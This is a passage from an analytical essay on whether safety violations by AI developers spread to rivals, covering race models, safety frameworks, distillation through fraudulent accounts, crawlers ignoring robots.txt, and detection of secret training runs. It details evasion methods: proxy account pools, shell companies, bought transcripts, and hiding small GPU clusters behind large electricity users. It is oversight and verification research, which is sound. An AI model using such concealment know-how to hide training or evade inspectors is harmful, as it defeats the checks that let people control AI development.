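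Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If e is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ is 1, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% when μ is 6. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, since splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

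Less enmity always reduces the danger. In the two-team example, halving e leads both teams to choose total safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study one way of reducing enmity, in which developers promise to share extremely large profits from AI. A developer that expects a share of its rival's profits has less reason to take risks to beat that rival.

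The model has no rule and no enforcer, but we can apply it to violations by supposing that a release standard sets a minimum level of safety and that a team violates it by choosing a lower level. The teams choose only once, so none can watch what a rival does and respond.

### Races with more than one outcome

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) removes that last restriction. In it, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to a flat-out race. Whether they race depends on the hazard rate, which reflects the danger of catastrophe. At low hazard rates, racing is an equilibrium, and two equally safe firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. At intermediate rates, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

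This qualifies the earlier model, in which the teams' circumstances determined how much safety they chose. Here, the same two firms with the same technology might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. But the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI development can, so developers with good safety research could still race because each expects the other to.

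The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show where the two outcomes come from. Two teams that always act safely receive 59 each. A team that is always unsafe against a safe rival receives 121.6 if it avoids disaster, and the safe rival receives 5.4. Two unsafe teams receive 68 each if they avoid disaster. A team's gain from being unsafe is its payoff minus what it would receive by acting safely.

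| Chance of disaster for an unsafe team | Gain if the rival is safe | Gain if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +62.6 | +62.6 |
| 30% | +26.1 | +42.2 |
| 60% | −10.4 | +21.8 |
| 95% | −52.9 | −2.0 |

With no risk of disaster, the gain from cutting corners is the same whatever the rival does. As the risk rises, the gap between the two columns widens, because a team with a safe rival has 59 to lose and a team with an unsafe rival has only 5.4. At a 60% risk, neither team would cut corners first, but each would do so if the other did. The same is true at any risk between about 52% and 92%.

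In these payoffs, a disaster harms only the team that causes it. A real catastrophe could also ruin the careful developer, which would then have even less to protect by holding back, unless its own recklessness added a lot to the danger.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Developers have written this dependence on rivals into their own safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI, to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI said it would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

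Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. OpenAI has since published a separate document on its legal obligations, in which it says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to use a rival as an excuse, but the condition about overall risk may be weaker than it looks. If a rival has already released a model that can help people build a weapon, a second such model may add little to the danger. The second developer could then argue that its own violation is almost harmless, and a third could make the same argument even more easily.

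Anthropic's policy instead lists when the company will hold back. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in early December, contains two promises to delay development if necessary. Both concern highly capable models, broadly those that could take over or greatly speed up AI research.

The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument. Anthropic will then reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, delaying if necessary.

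The policy leaves a gap between these two cases. If Anthropic and two rivals are close together and one rival is careless, Anthropic has not promised to delay, however careful the other rival is. It has also not promised a delay if it lacks strong evidence about a rival, perhaps because the rival hides what it does. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but this is a much weaker commitment than a promise to pause.

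Such a conditional promise can still help. In a race where both outcomes are possible, a developer that expects its rival to match its restraint has more reason to hold back. But the developers must be able to check each other's safeguards, and one careless developer can undo the arrangement.

### Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what its rivals did, if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

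Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justified this as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive saying more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

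When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, as well as competition. Some of the protections might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. For instance, the think tank RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic might therefore have had to revise its policy even without rivals.

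The developer also wasn't responding to a particular violation, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The decision is therefore decent evidence that a developer will loosen its pledges because of what it expects rivals to do, but it doesn't show one violation causing another.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* of a possible vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages developers to loosen their commitments further. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz raised a related worry, asking why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

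The same feedback can spread restraint. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its original policy in 2023. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX both responded favourably when Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A general slowdown that preserves everyone's position hurts the leader less than it hurts those trying to catch up, so the favourable responses are weaker evidence of restraint than a delayed model would be.

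Even people who want a pause accept that a rival's conduct matters. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. They disagree about whether to try restraint first, but both would ultimately make restraint depend on what the rival does.

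### A permitted change or a broken pledge?

In November 2026 critics of Anthropic returned to the February decision. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety and published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the organisers cited the dropped commitments to pause.

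Anthropic did weaken its pledge, but it is hard to argue that it made this change "quietly". The company published the new policy, with a long explanation, on the day it took effect.

A developer breaks a pledge if it acts against a promise still in force, but not if it first revises the promise through its own procedure and then acts under the new terms. Anthropic's current policy allows changes that its board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

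Anthropic has also broken a pledge in a minor way. It violated its policy by finishing a round of safety evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, which it disclosed in October 2024. It then extended the interval to six months, which was a permitted change.

By this test, the February decision looks like a permitted change. Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision, and said it was making the change before its models reached the higher levels of capability. Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely nevertheless consider its commitments broken. Their view has some force, because a promise to pause is meant to bind a company when pausing would hurt its business, and the promise is worth little if the company can withdraw it as that time approaches.

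The distinction matters for punishment, since an enforcer that punishes only violations has nothing to punish here. It matters much less for competition. A rival that had been counting on Anthropic to pause in a dangerous situation can no longer do so, whether Anthropic broke the promise or withdrew it properly, and the rival's own restraint now puts it at a greater disadvantage. A whole industry could therefore move from strong pledges to weak ones without any developer violating a pledge.

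Competition may have led AI developers to follow one another into military work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, and all gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. But governments were also offering all of them work, so each company could have changed its policy even if it had ignored its rivals.

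### Blame for a common practice

Defenders of the view that violators give each other cover can reply that critics may blame a developer less for breaking a rule if most of the industry does the same, even when everyone knows who broke it. A developer could then escape blame because others had broken the rule too.

Suppose each of five developers would gain 5 by dropping a safeguard. The first to do so loses 10 in reputation, as customers leave and staff resign. The loss shrinks by 2 for each other developer that has already dropped it, because the decision looks more normal. If two others have dropped it, a developer would lose 6 by following them, so it does better to keep the safeguard. If three others have, it would lose only 4, so it gains by dropping it too.

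This gives developers a motive to follow one another. But suspicion of each violator stays at 100% and only the punishment shrinks, so it is not blame dilution.

The difference affects how violations spread. A general rise in violations creates no cover under shared suspicion, but critics are most tolerant when everybody violates. Tolerance can therefore produce two equilibria, as an overloaded enforcer can, even though the critics have enough time to condemn each violator and choose not to.

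A developer can't excuse itself by pointing to a rival's practice that nobody knows about. Under shared suspicion, however, a violator benefits if investigators believe that a rival could have committed the violation, even if the rival is innocent.

The November statement is evidence against the idea that critics readily tolerate a practice because it is common. It opens by saying that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing to build superintelligence, yet it condemns only Anthropic. Its stated reason is that Anthropic alone presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. Other developers might conclude that they would face less criticism if they promised less.

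But this blame may not have hurt Anthropic much. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, and that Anthropic's stock market launch raised over $81 billion, the most ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nobody can know how much it would have raised without the statement, but investors clearly still wanted to buy shares.

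Outsiders may also tolerate some carelessness because of how they assess developers. If they only rank developers against each other, no company's rank changes when all of them become more careless by the same amount. The Future of Life Institute partly avoids this by also grading companies, and it gave three of them failing grades in its summer 2026 index.

Better investigation reduces doubt about who committed a violation, but it doesn't reduce tolerance of violations. To do that, an enforcer would need to fix the penalty in advance, so that the fifth developer to break a rule was punished as severely as the first. To reduce competitive pressure as well, it would need to remove the violator's lead, for instance by suspending the offending model. In the opening example, if the enforcer cancelled A's advantage and restored B's earnings to 5, B's gain from violating would fall from 3 back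 to 2. A fine that left A's advantage intact would not reduce the pressure on B to follow.

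## First disputed point: which violations by AI developers leave several suspects

One developer's conduct can lower suspicion of another only when an enforcer notices a violation and cannot tell who committed it. In many breaches by AI developers, the culprit is obvious, as when a company releases a model without the agreed safety tests or announces that it is weakening a pledge. Several suspects are more likely to remain when developers try to hide a violation, such as copying a rival's model, taking data from websites that forbid it, or training a model above an agreed limit.

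### Copying a rival's model through disguised accounts

In unauthorised distillation, a developer starts by sending a huge number of questions to a rival's model. The questions arrive on the rival's servers, so the rival has a record of them, but it may not know which developer is asking because the accounts are in other names.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through a combined total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

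Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. A single account would reveal little, since a request to analyse data is normal. The copying stood out because coordinated accounts sent huge numbers of similar requests focused on the same few skills.

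To find out who was responsible, Anthropic compared network addresses, the technical details of each request, and signs that accounts shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The request details led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions.

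By September, Anthropic had reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for five of them, though these cover periods of very different lengths.

| Developer | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
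| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime.

That month, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory on distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, all of which Anthropic had also accused, and added StepFun. The agencies said the six companies had copied versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. OpenAI has been drawing attention to such copying since early 2025, Anthropic notes, and Google has published its own tracker of it.

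The overlap between the two lists is reassuring, but the agencies may not have reached their conclusions independently, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The agencies also got at least one date wrong. They wrote that DeepSeek had copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September.

TechInformed reported after the February announcement that none of the three developers had responded publicly. When Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba became public in June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and attributed the accusation to American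 anxiety about losing technological dominance. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had itself agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

These responses cast doubt on whether the copying was wrong, or on whether Anthropic is in a position to complain. Neither includes the defence one would expect from a suspect relying on shared suspicion, which is that another developer sent the requests.

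### Shared accounts and bought transcripts

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so evidence that traces a violation only to a shared pool leaves several suspects.

Suppose three developers use a pool equally, and a batch of copying could have come from any of them. Suspicion of each is 33%. If one of them doubles its copying, suspicion of each of the others falls to 25%. Now suppose the batch's technical details are 20 times as likely if developer B sent it as if either of the others did. Suspicion of B then starts at 91% and falls only to 87% when another developer doubles its copying. Anthropic's evidence for the large campaigns seems to be at least this strong, since it identifies particular organisations and not just the pools they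 used.

Even for a batch of requests without such details, the figures may overstate how much the presence of other suspects protects a guilty developer, because more than one developer can copy Claude. Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba was behind 151 million exchanges was no reason to think Moonshot innocent. One developer's copying reduces suspicion of another only when the question is which of them sent a particular set of requests.

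A developer can hide better if it never uses the accounts itself. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors got them from intermediaries, such as third-party apps, that had logged the conversations. Anthropic might trace such a conversation to the intermediary and still not know who trained a model on it. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax.

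Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude. One of Moonshot's customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage with what they thought was a Chinese model. An investigator who relied only on the content of those requests might have blamed the customer.

Nobody can count the other arrangements like these that have not come to light. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how common the practice is across China's AI sector.

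Even without knowing which developer is responsible, Anthropic can ban accounts, demand proof of identity and make Claude's answers less useful for training. Zhipu, for instance, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a model from another American developer. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Defences like these reduce what a violator gains even when there are several suspects.

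Punishing a developer does require knowing which one is responsible. Anthropic asked US lawmakers to penalise the Chinese developers and pointed out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Lawfare considers action against particular companies more promising than restrictions on resellers, who would adapt, but notes that the wider trade relationship between the United States and China would complicate it. In the largest cases, American authorities may therefore hesitate to punish a violator even after they have detected the violation and identified who committed it.

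### Crawlers that ignore a website's instructions

AI developers also collect text from websites with automated programs called crawlers. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell particular crawlers which pages to avoid, but the file can't block them. *terms.txt* (2026) describes it as a statement of preferences that website owners are trying to use as a licensing system. Owners have still come to depend on it. Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from covering almost none of the text from the most actively maintained websites in a set of common training collections to covering more than a quarter of it.

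In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) at Duke University changed the instructions in robots.txt and used the university's web logs to see how 130 crawlers behaved over 40 days. Crawlers were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

Other research is more favourable to the largest companies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises one study in which major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt and another in which AI crawlers obeyed it moderately well. Some of the apparent violations in the second study were due to spoofing, in which one crawler uses another's name.

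Spoofing is easy because a crawler identifies itself with a line of text that its operator can write freely. The 130 crawlers in the Duke study all gave a name, but many other visitors did not. A website's owner can sometimes check a crawler's name against a list of network addresses its operator publishes. If a crawler poses as an ordinary web browser and uses rented addresses, the suspects include any AI developer, search company or data broker that might want the page.

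A dispute in August 2025 shows how hard it can be to choose among suspects. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising a crawler as an ordinary browser to get around restrictions. Cloudflare had set up new websites that told all crawlers to stay away, then asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare estimated that the disguised crawler was making three to six million requests a day.

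Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from Browserbase, a company that runs automated browsers for many customers. Perplexity said it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question isn't the same as crawling.

Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages their owner had put off limits, but it doesn't show who made the millions of other requests. If Perplexity was right about Browserbase, many of that company's customers could have made them, and an increase in violations by some customers would have made the rest less suspect. This is closer to shared suspicion than the large copying campaigns are, although nothing in the dispute suggests that one customer's conduct made another more willing to break the rules.

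The disguise may also simply be a way to gain access. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews research that found website owners have restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than those of other developers. A developer that wanted to shift blame onto a notorious suspect might disguise its crawler as one of OpenAI's, but many websites would then block it. Disguising the crawler as an ordinary browser avoids this problem. As with Turla's use of Iranian hacking tools, confusion about who is responsible may be a side effect.

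The usual response to a crawler is also mild. A small website can block it but has little reason to investigate who sent it. The website may also block anything that looks automated, which can weaken the incentive to obey its instructions. Suppose it blocks 20% of the crawlers that follow its instructions and 70% of those that don't, so disobeying raises a crawler's risk of being blocked by 50 percentage points. If it blocks 60% of obedient crawlers and 80% of the others after a wave of violations, disobeying adds only 20 points. Earlier violations then encourage later ones, but because of careless blocking rather than blame dilution.

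A large publisher can sue, and ignoring robots.txt may have legal consequences. A lawsuit can also help the publisher identify who used its text. If a court orders a developer to hand over its training records, the publisher may find its pages there even if it could not identify the crawler from its own logs. Without those records, a developer that bought the text from a data broker would be as hard to identify as one that bought transcripts of Claude.

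### Secret training runs and the threat of sabotage

A developer can secretly train a model above an agreed limit on its own chips in its own buildings. No victim sees the violation, and nobody outside the training run has a record of it comparable to a website's log of visits or Anthropic's log of requests.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no major power would let a rival gain a decisive lead by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect a state to spy on the rival's project and then secretly sabotage it. If that failed, the state could move on to open cyberattacks and eventually physical attacks on data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and argue that if every state expects others to disable such a project, none will attempt one.

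Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI projects for the threat of sabotage to deter anyone. A state under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming and knows who launched them. AI progress is gradual, so it is unclear when a rival should act, and a developer might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites. Even if a rival can see the project, it may misjudge how capable the AI is.

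AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that chips and data centres can be misleading signs of progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 partly because DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. A state might therefore miss a real project, or attack a harmless one, for example if it thought chips bought for a national cloud service were meant for building superintelligence.

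In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis recommends acting at an earlier stage that is easier to monitor, such as when a rival manufactures advanced chips or gathers many of them in data centres.

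Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think that even fully automated AI research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and respond. They also argue that a threat can deter without an exact trigger. American generals, for example, have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive.

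Hendrycks and Khoja write that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if no one can tell who carried out the sabotage. That seems right, but it concerns the saboteur's identity. Wildeford and Delaney were mainly worried about identifying who had launched an attack using AI. Shared suspicion of a secret training run raises the different problem of finding out whose project it is.

For sabotage, knowing where a project is matters more than knowing who owns it. A state that has found the right data centre can disable it without identifying the company inside, but a list of suspects is not much use if the state doesn't know where to look. The critics' strongest objection is therefore that states may be unable to see a dangerous project, in which case its developer doesn't need a rival to draw suspicion away from it.

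Sabotage itself could leave several suspects, however. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, which helps hide many cyberattacks. A state whose training run failed might blame a fault or any of several rivals. If one rival sabotaged more often, each of the others would attract less suspicion and could attack with less fear of retaliation. Supporters of MAIM might welcome this because it makes the threat of sabotage more believable, but states could also sabotage harmless projects at less risk.

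### Is a secret project unseen or untraced?

Researchers have worked on detecting secret training runs by looking for the chips, electricity and people they require. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

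Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or how it is being used. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, needs about 10 megawatts and a large cooling plant that is usually visible in satellite images. A data centre equal to 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that an owner trying to conceal a site could hide the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

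A developer could spread its training over several sites of 5,000 chips, with each site needing only about 6 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) also describes spread-out training as a growing challenge for inspectors.

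Splitting a project into many small sites makes each one harder to notice but gives inspectors more to find. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that a developer could leave unregistered under one draft treaty. Each cluster uses about as much electricity as 20 American households, day and night. A cluster on its own meter would be easy to spot, so a developer would have to hide it behind the meter of a larger electricity user. About 235,000 sites in the United States use enough electricity to hide one.

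A training run of 10^26 computing operations would need about 130 of these clusters. If inspectors visited just under 3,000 randomly chosen possible sites a year, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. That number rises to about 6,700 if developers can also hide small clusters inside much larger electricity users. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

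| Size of the training run | Clusters of 16 chips needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 13 | About 24,100 |
| 10^26 operations | 131 | About 2,650 |
| 10^27 operations | 1,313 | About 270 |

The table assumes that inspectors always recognise a cluster when they visit it, and Parshall leaves aside sites that generate their own power off the grid. Inspectors might struggle to enforce a limit as low as 10^25 operations, but larger secret runs look surprisingly easy to detect. A developer could use one big site instead of small clusters. A run of 10^27 operations would then need about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to hide that load.

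Finding a cluster would usually also help inspectors trace who runs it. They could examine the machines, question the host and find out who maintained them. Parshall expects 130 clusters to need one or two full-time technicians, and electricians and internet providers might also notice something odd. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors interview people like these and draw on whistleblowers. An employee who reports a secret project probably knows who runs it, so the enforcer may learn who is responsible at the same time as it learns of the violation.

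Attribution is also fairly easy if a developer breaks the limit in a data centre that inspectors already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training from a data centre's power use. In one test, the method flagged 68% of training runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all within six. Inspectors would know which company operated the building, although they might still have to ask which customer had rented the chips.

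Hiding a large training run under the sea would also be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that undersea training runs on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s are technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance.

Whether a developer would take the risk depends on its gain and the penalty. Parshall uses the rule that evading a limit pays only if

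probability of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

Detection deters evasion much less when inspectors cannot trace violations to the right developer. If a developer has a 95% chance of being caught, evasion is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 19 times the penalty. But if inspectors detect 95% of secret runs and can trace only half of those to the right developer, the chance of being caught falls to 47.5%, and evasion is worthwhile once the gain exceeds about 90% of the penalty.

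This calculation assumes that a developer keeps its gain unless inspectors identify it as the violator. But if inspectors find the clusters and seize the chips before training ends, the developer loses most of the benefit even if nobody can prove who was in charge. Shared suspicion would protect the developer mainly if the evidence appeared after training ended.

That might happen if a model that plainly exceeded the limit turned up on the internet and nobody admitted to training it. Suppose the training run must have used 20,000 chips. Developer A can't account for 30,000 of its chips, B can't account for 25,000, and C can't account for 2,000. C is missing too few chips to have trained the model, so A and B remain suspects. If A then accounted for its missing chips, B would be the only suspect. A's poor record-keeping therefore makes it harder to blame B, even if A has done nothing else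 wrong.

A secret run could leave several suspects, but only if inspectors found evidence of the violation and none of the site, the staff or the owner of the chips. On the evidence so far, a developer planning such a run has more reason to worry about being discovered than to expect inspectors to blame someone else.

### Few suspects and good traces

The next table compares these violations. It separates the large copying campaigns from bought transcripts, and includes sabotage, because the traces they leave differ so much in quality.

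| Violation | What the enforcer sees | Who could be responsible | How good the trace is | Who would respond | Room for shared suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model through fraudulent accounts | Millions of requests on its own servers | Developers that use the same proxies | Good for the largest campaigns | The copied developer; governments | Small |
| Training on bought transcripts | Requests that may look like ordinary use | Any customer of the reseller | Poor without the buyer's records | The copied developer; governments | Large |
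| Crawling under a false name or none | Visits to its pages | AI developers, search companies and data brokers | Often poor | Website owners; courts | Large, but penalties are usually mild |
| Secret training at one large site | Unusual buildings or power use | The site's operator or its customers | Good once someone finds the site | Regulators; rival states | Small |
| Secret training across many small sites | Often nothing | Anyone with enough unaccounted chips | Poor until a site or an informant turns up | Regulators; rival states | Small unless evidence of the run appears by itself |
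| Sabotage of a rival's training run | A failure that may look accidental | Several rival states, or nobody | Often poor | The state whose project failed | Large |

Blame dilution could matter in frontier AI even though few companies can train the most capable models. If the evidence fits two developers equally well, each receives only half the suspicion, which could be enough to make a violation worthwhile. A sceptic could argue more strongly that blame dilution matters little because everybody is watching these companies.

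When there are few suspects, each developer starts with less cover, but that cover depends more on what its rivals do. If one of two equally suspect developers doubles its rate of violations, suspicion of the other falls from 50% to 33%. In a group of ten, the same change would lower suspicion of each of the others only from 10% to about 9%.

The visibility of frontier developers is a better reason for doubt than their number, because the earlier numerical results showed that the number of suspects hardly matters once the trace is good. The sceptic is therefore probably right about violations that depend on a huge data centre or a public release.

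Visibility helps much less when a developer acts through somebody else. The public can know where a company's data centres are without knowing which transcripts it bought or which broker supplied its web pages. The suspects also include companies beyond the few at the frontier. All seven developers in Anthropic's September report were trying to catch up with it, and almost any company can run a crawler.

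An enforcer that can't tell the suspects apart may also treat them as a group. For instance, the United States could restrict every Chinese AI developer because some had copied American models. A developer that expected to be restricted whatever it did would have little to lose by copying too. Tracing would then matter even though all the suspects came from one country, because the developers that hadn't copied would need a way to prove it.

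Shared suspicion therefore seems to depend less on the number of developers than on the resellers, data vendors and browser services between them and their victims. Requiring those businesses to verify their customers and keep records could reduce shared suspicion more than closer monitoring of the developers' data centres would.

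## Second disputed point: what has been observed about why violations spread

Even if several developers could be to blame for a violation, one developer's conduct need not affect another's. A general rise in violations is weak evidence that it does. Shared suspicion, an overloaded enforcer, competition and imitation can all produce such a rise, but so can a common cause. If the price of a legal material doubles, every firm that uses it has more reason to buy an illegal substitute, even if no firm knows what the others are doing.

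### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what should stop contagion, so that a rise in A's violations no longer raises B's. The total number of violations is a poor way to tell them apart. Better tracing, for example, should reduce the total under most of these explanations, because it makes punishment more likely.

| Explanation | If the enforcer traces every violation | If the enforcer can punish more violators | Who should follow the first violator |
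|---|---|---|---|
| Shared suspicion | Contagion stops | Little changes | Actors whom investigators could confuse with it |
| Swamping | Contagion continues | Contagion weakens | Anyone policed by the same officials |
| Competition | Contagion continues | Contagion continues unless the penalty exceeds the gain from following | Its rivals |
| Imitation | Contagion continues | Contagion continues | Anyone who sees the violation, even without impunity or gain |

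Imitation here means copying a violation because others' conduct makes it look normal, permitted or workable.

The first prediction needs care because, under shared suspicion, contagion does not weaken steadily as tracing improves. The next table uses the simplified two-suspect case again, in which suspect 1's possible gains double and suspect 2's stay the same.

| How often the trace is right | Suspect 2's rate before | Suspect 2's rate after | Rise |
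|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Contagion is strongest when the trace is right about 90% of the time, and much of it remains at 99%. So if violations kept spreading after an enforcer improved its tracing from poor to fairly good, that would not count against shared suspicion. Only nearly perfect tracing clearly distinguishes shared suspicion from the other explanations.

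### A tax audit with only two auditors' worth of time

The laboratory experiment closest to these models is about tax evasion. Tan and Yim (2011), in *Can Strategic Uncertainty Help Deter Tax Evasion?*, put 192 students at Tilburg University into groups of eight for 30 rounds. In each round, a student received an income of either €25 or €10 and reported it to a computer that acted as the tax authority. A student who received €25 but reported €10 saved €10 in tax. If an audit caught them, they paid back the €10 plus a €10 fine, so cheating made them money on average whenever the chance of an audit was below 50%.

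The computer audited only low-income reports. For a third of the students, it audited each low report with a fixed probability of 40%. For the rest, it could audit at most two reports per group, so if a group filed one or two low reports, each was certain to be audited, but if it filed eight, each had a 25% chance.

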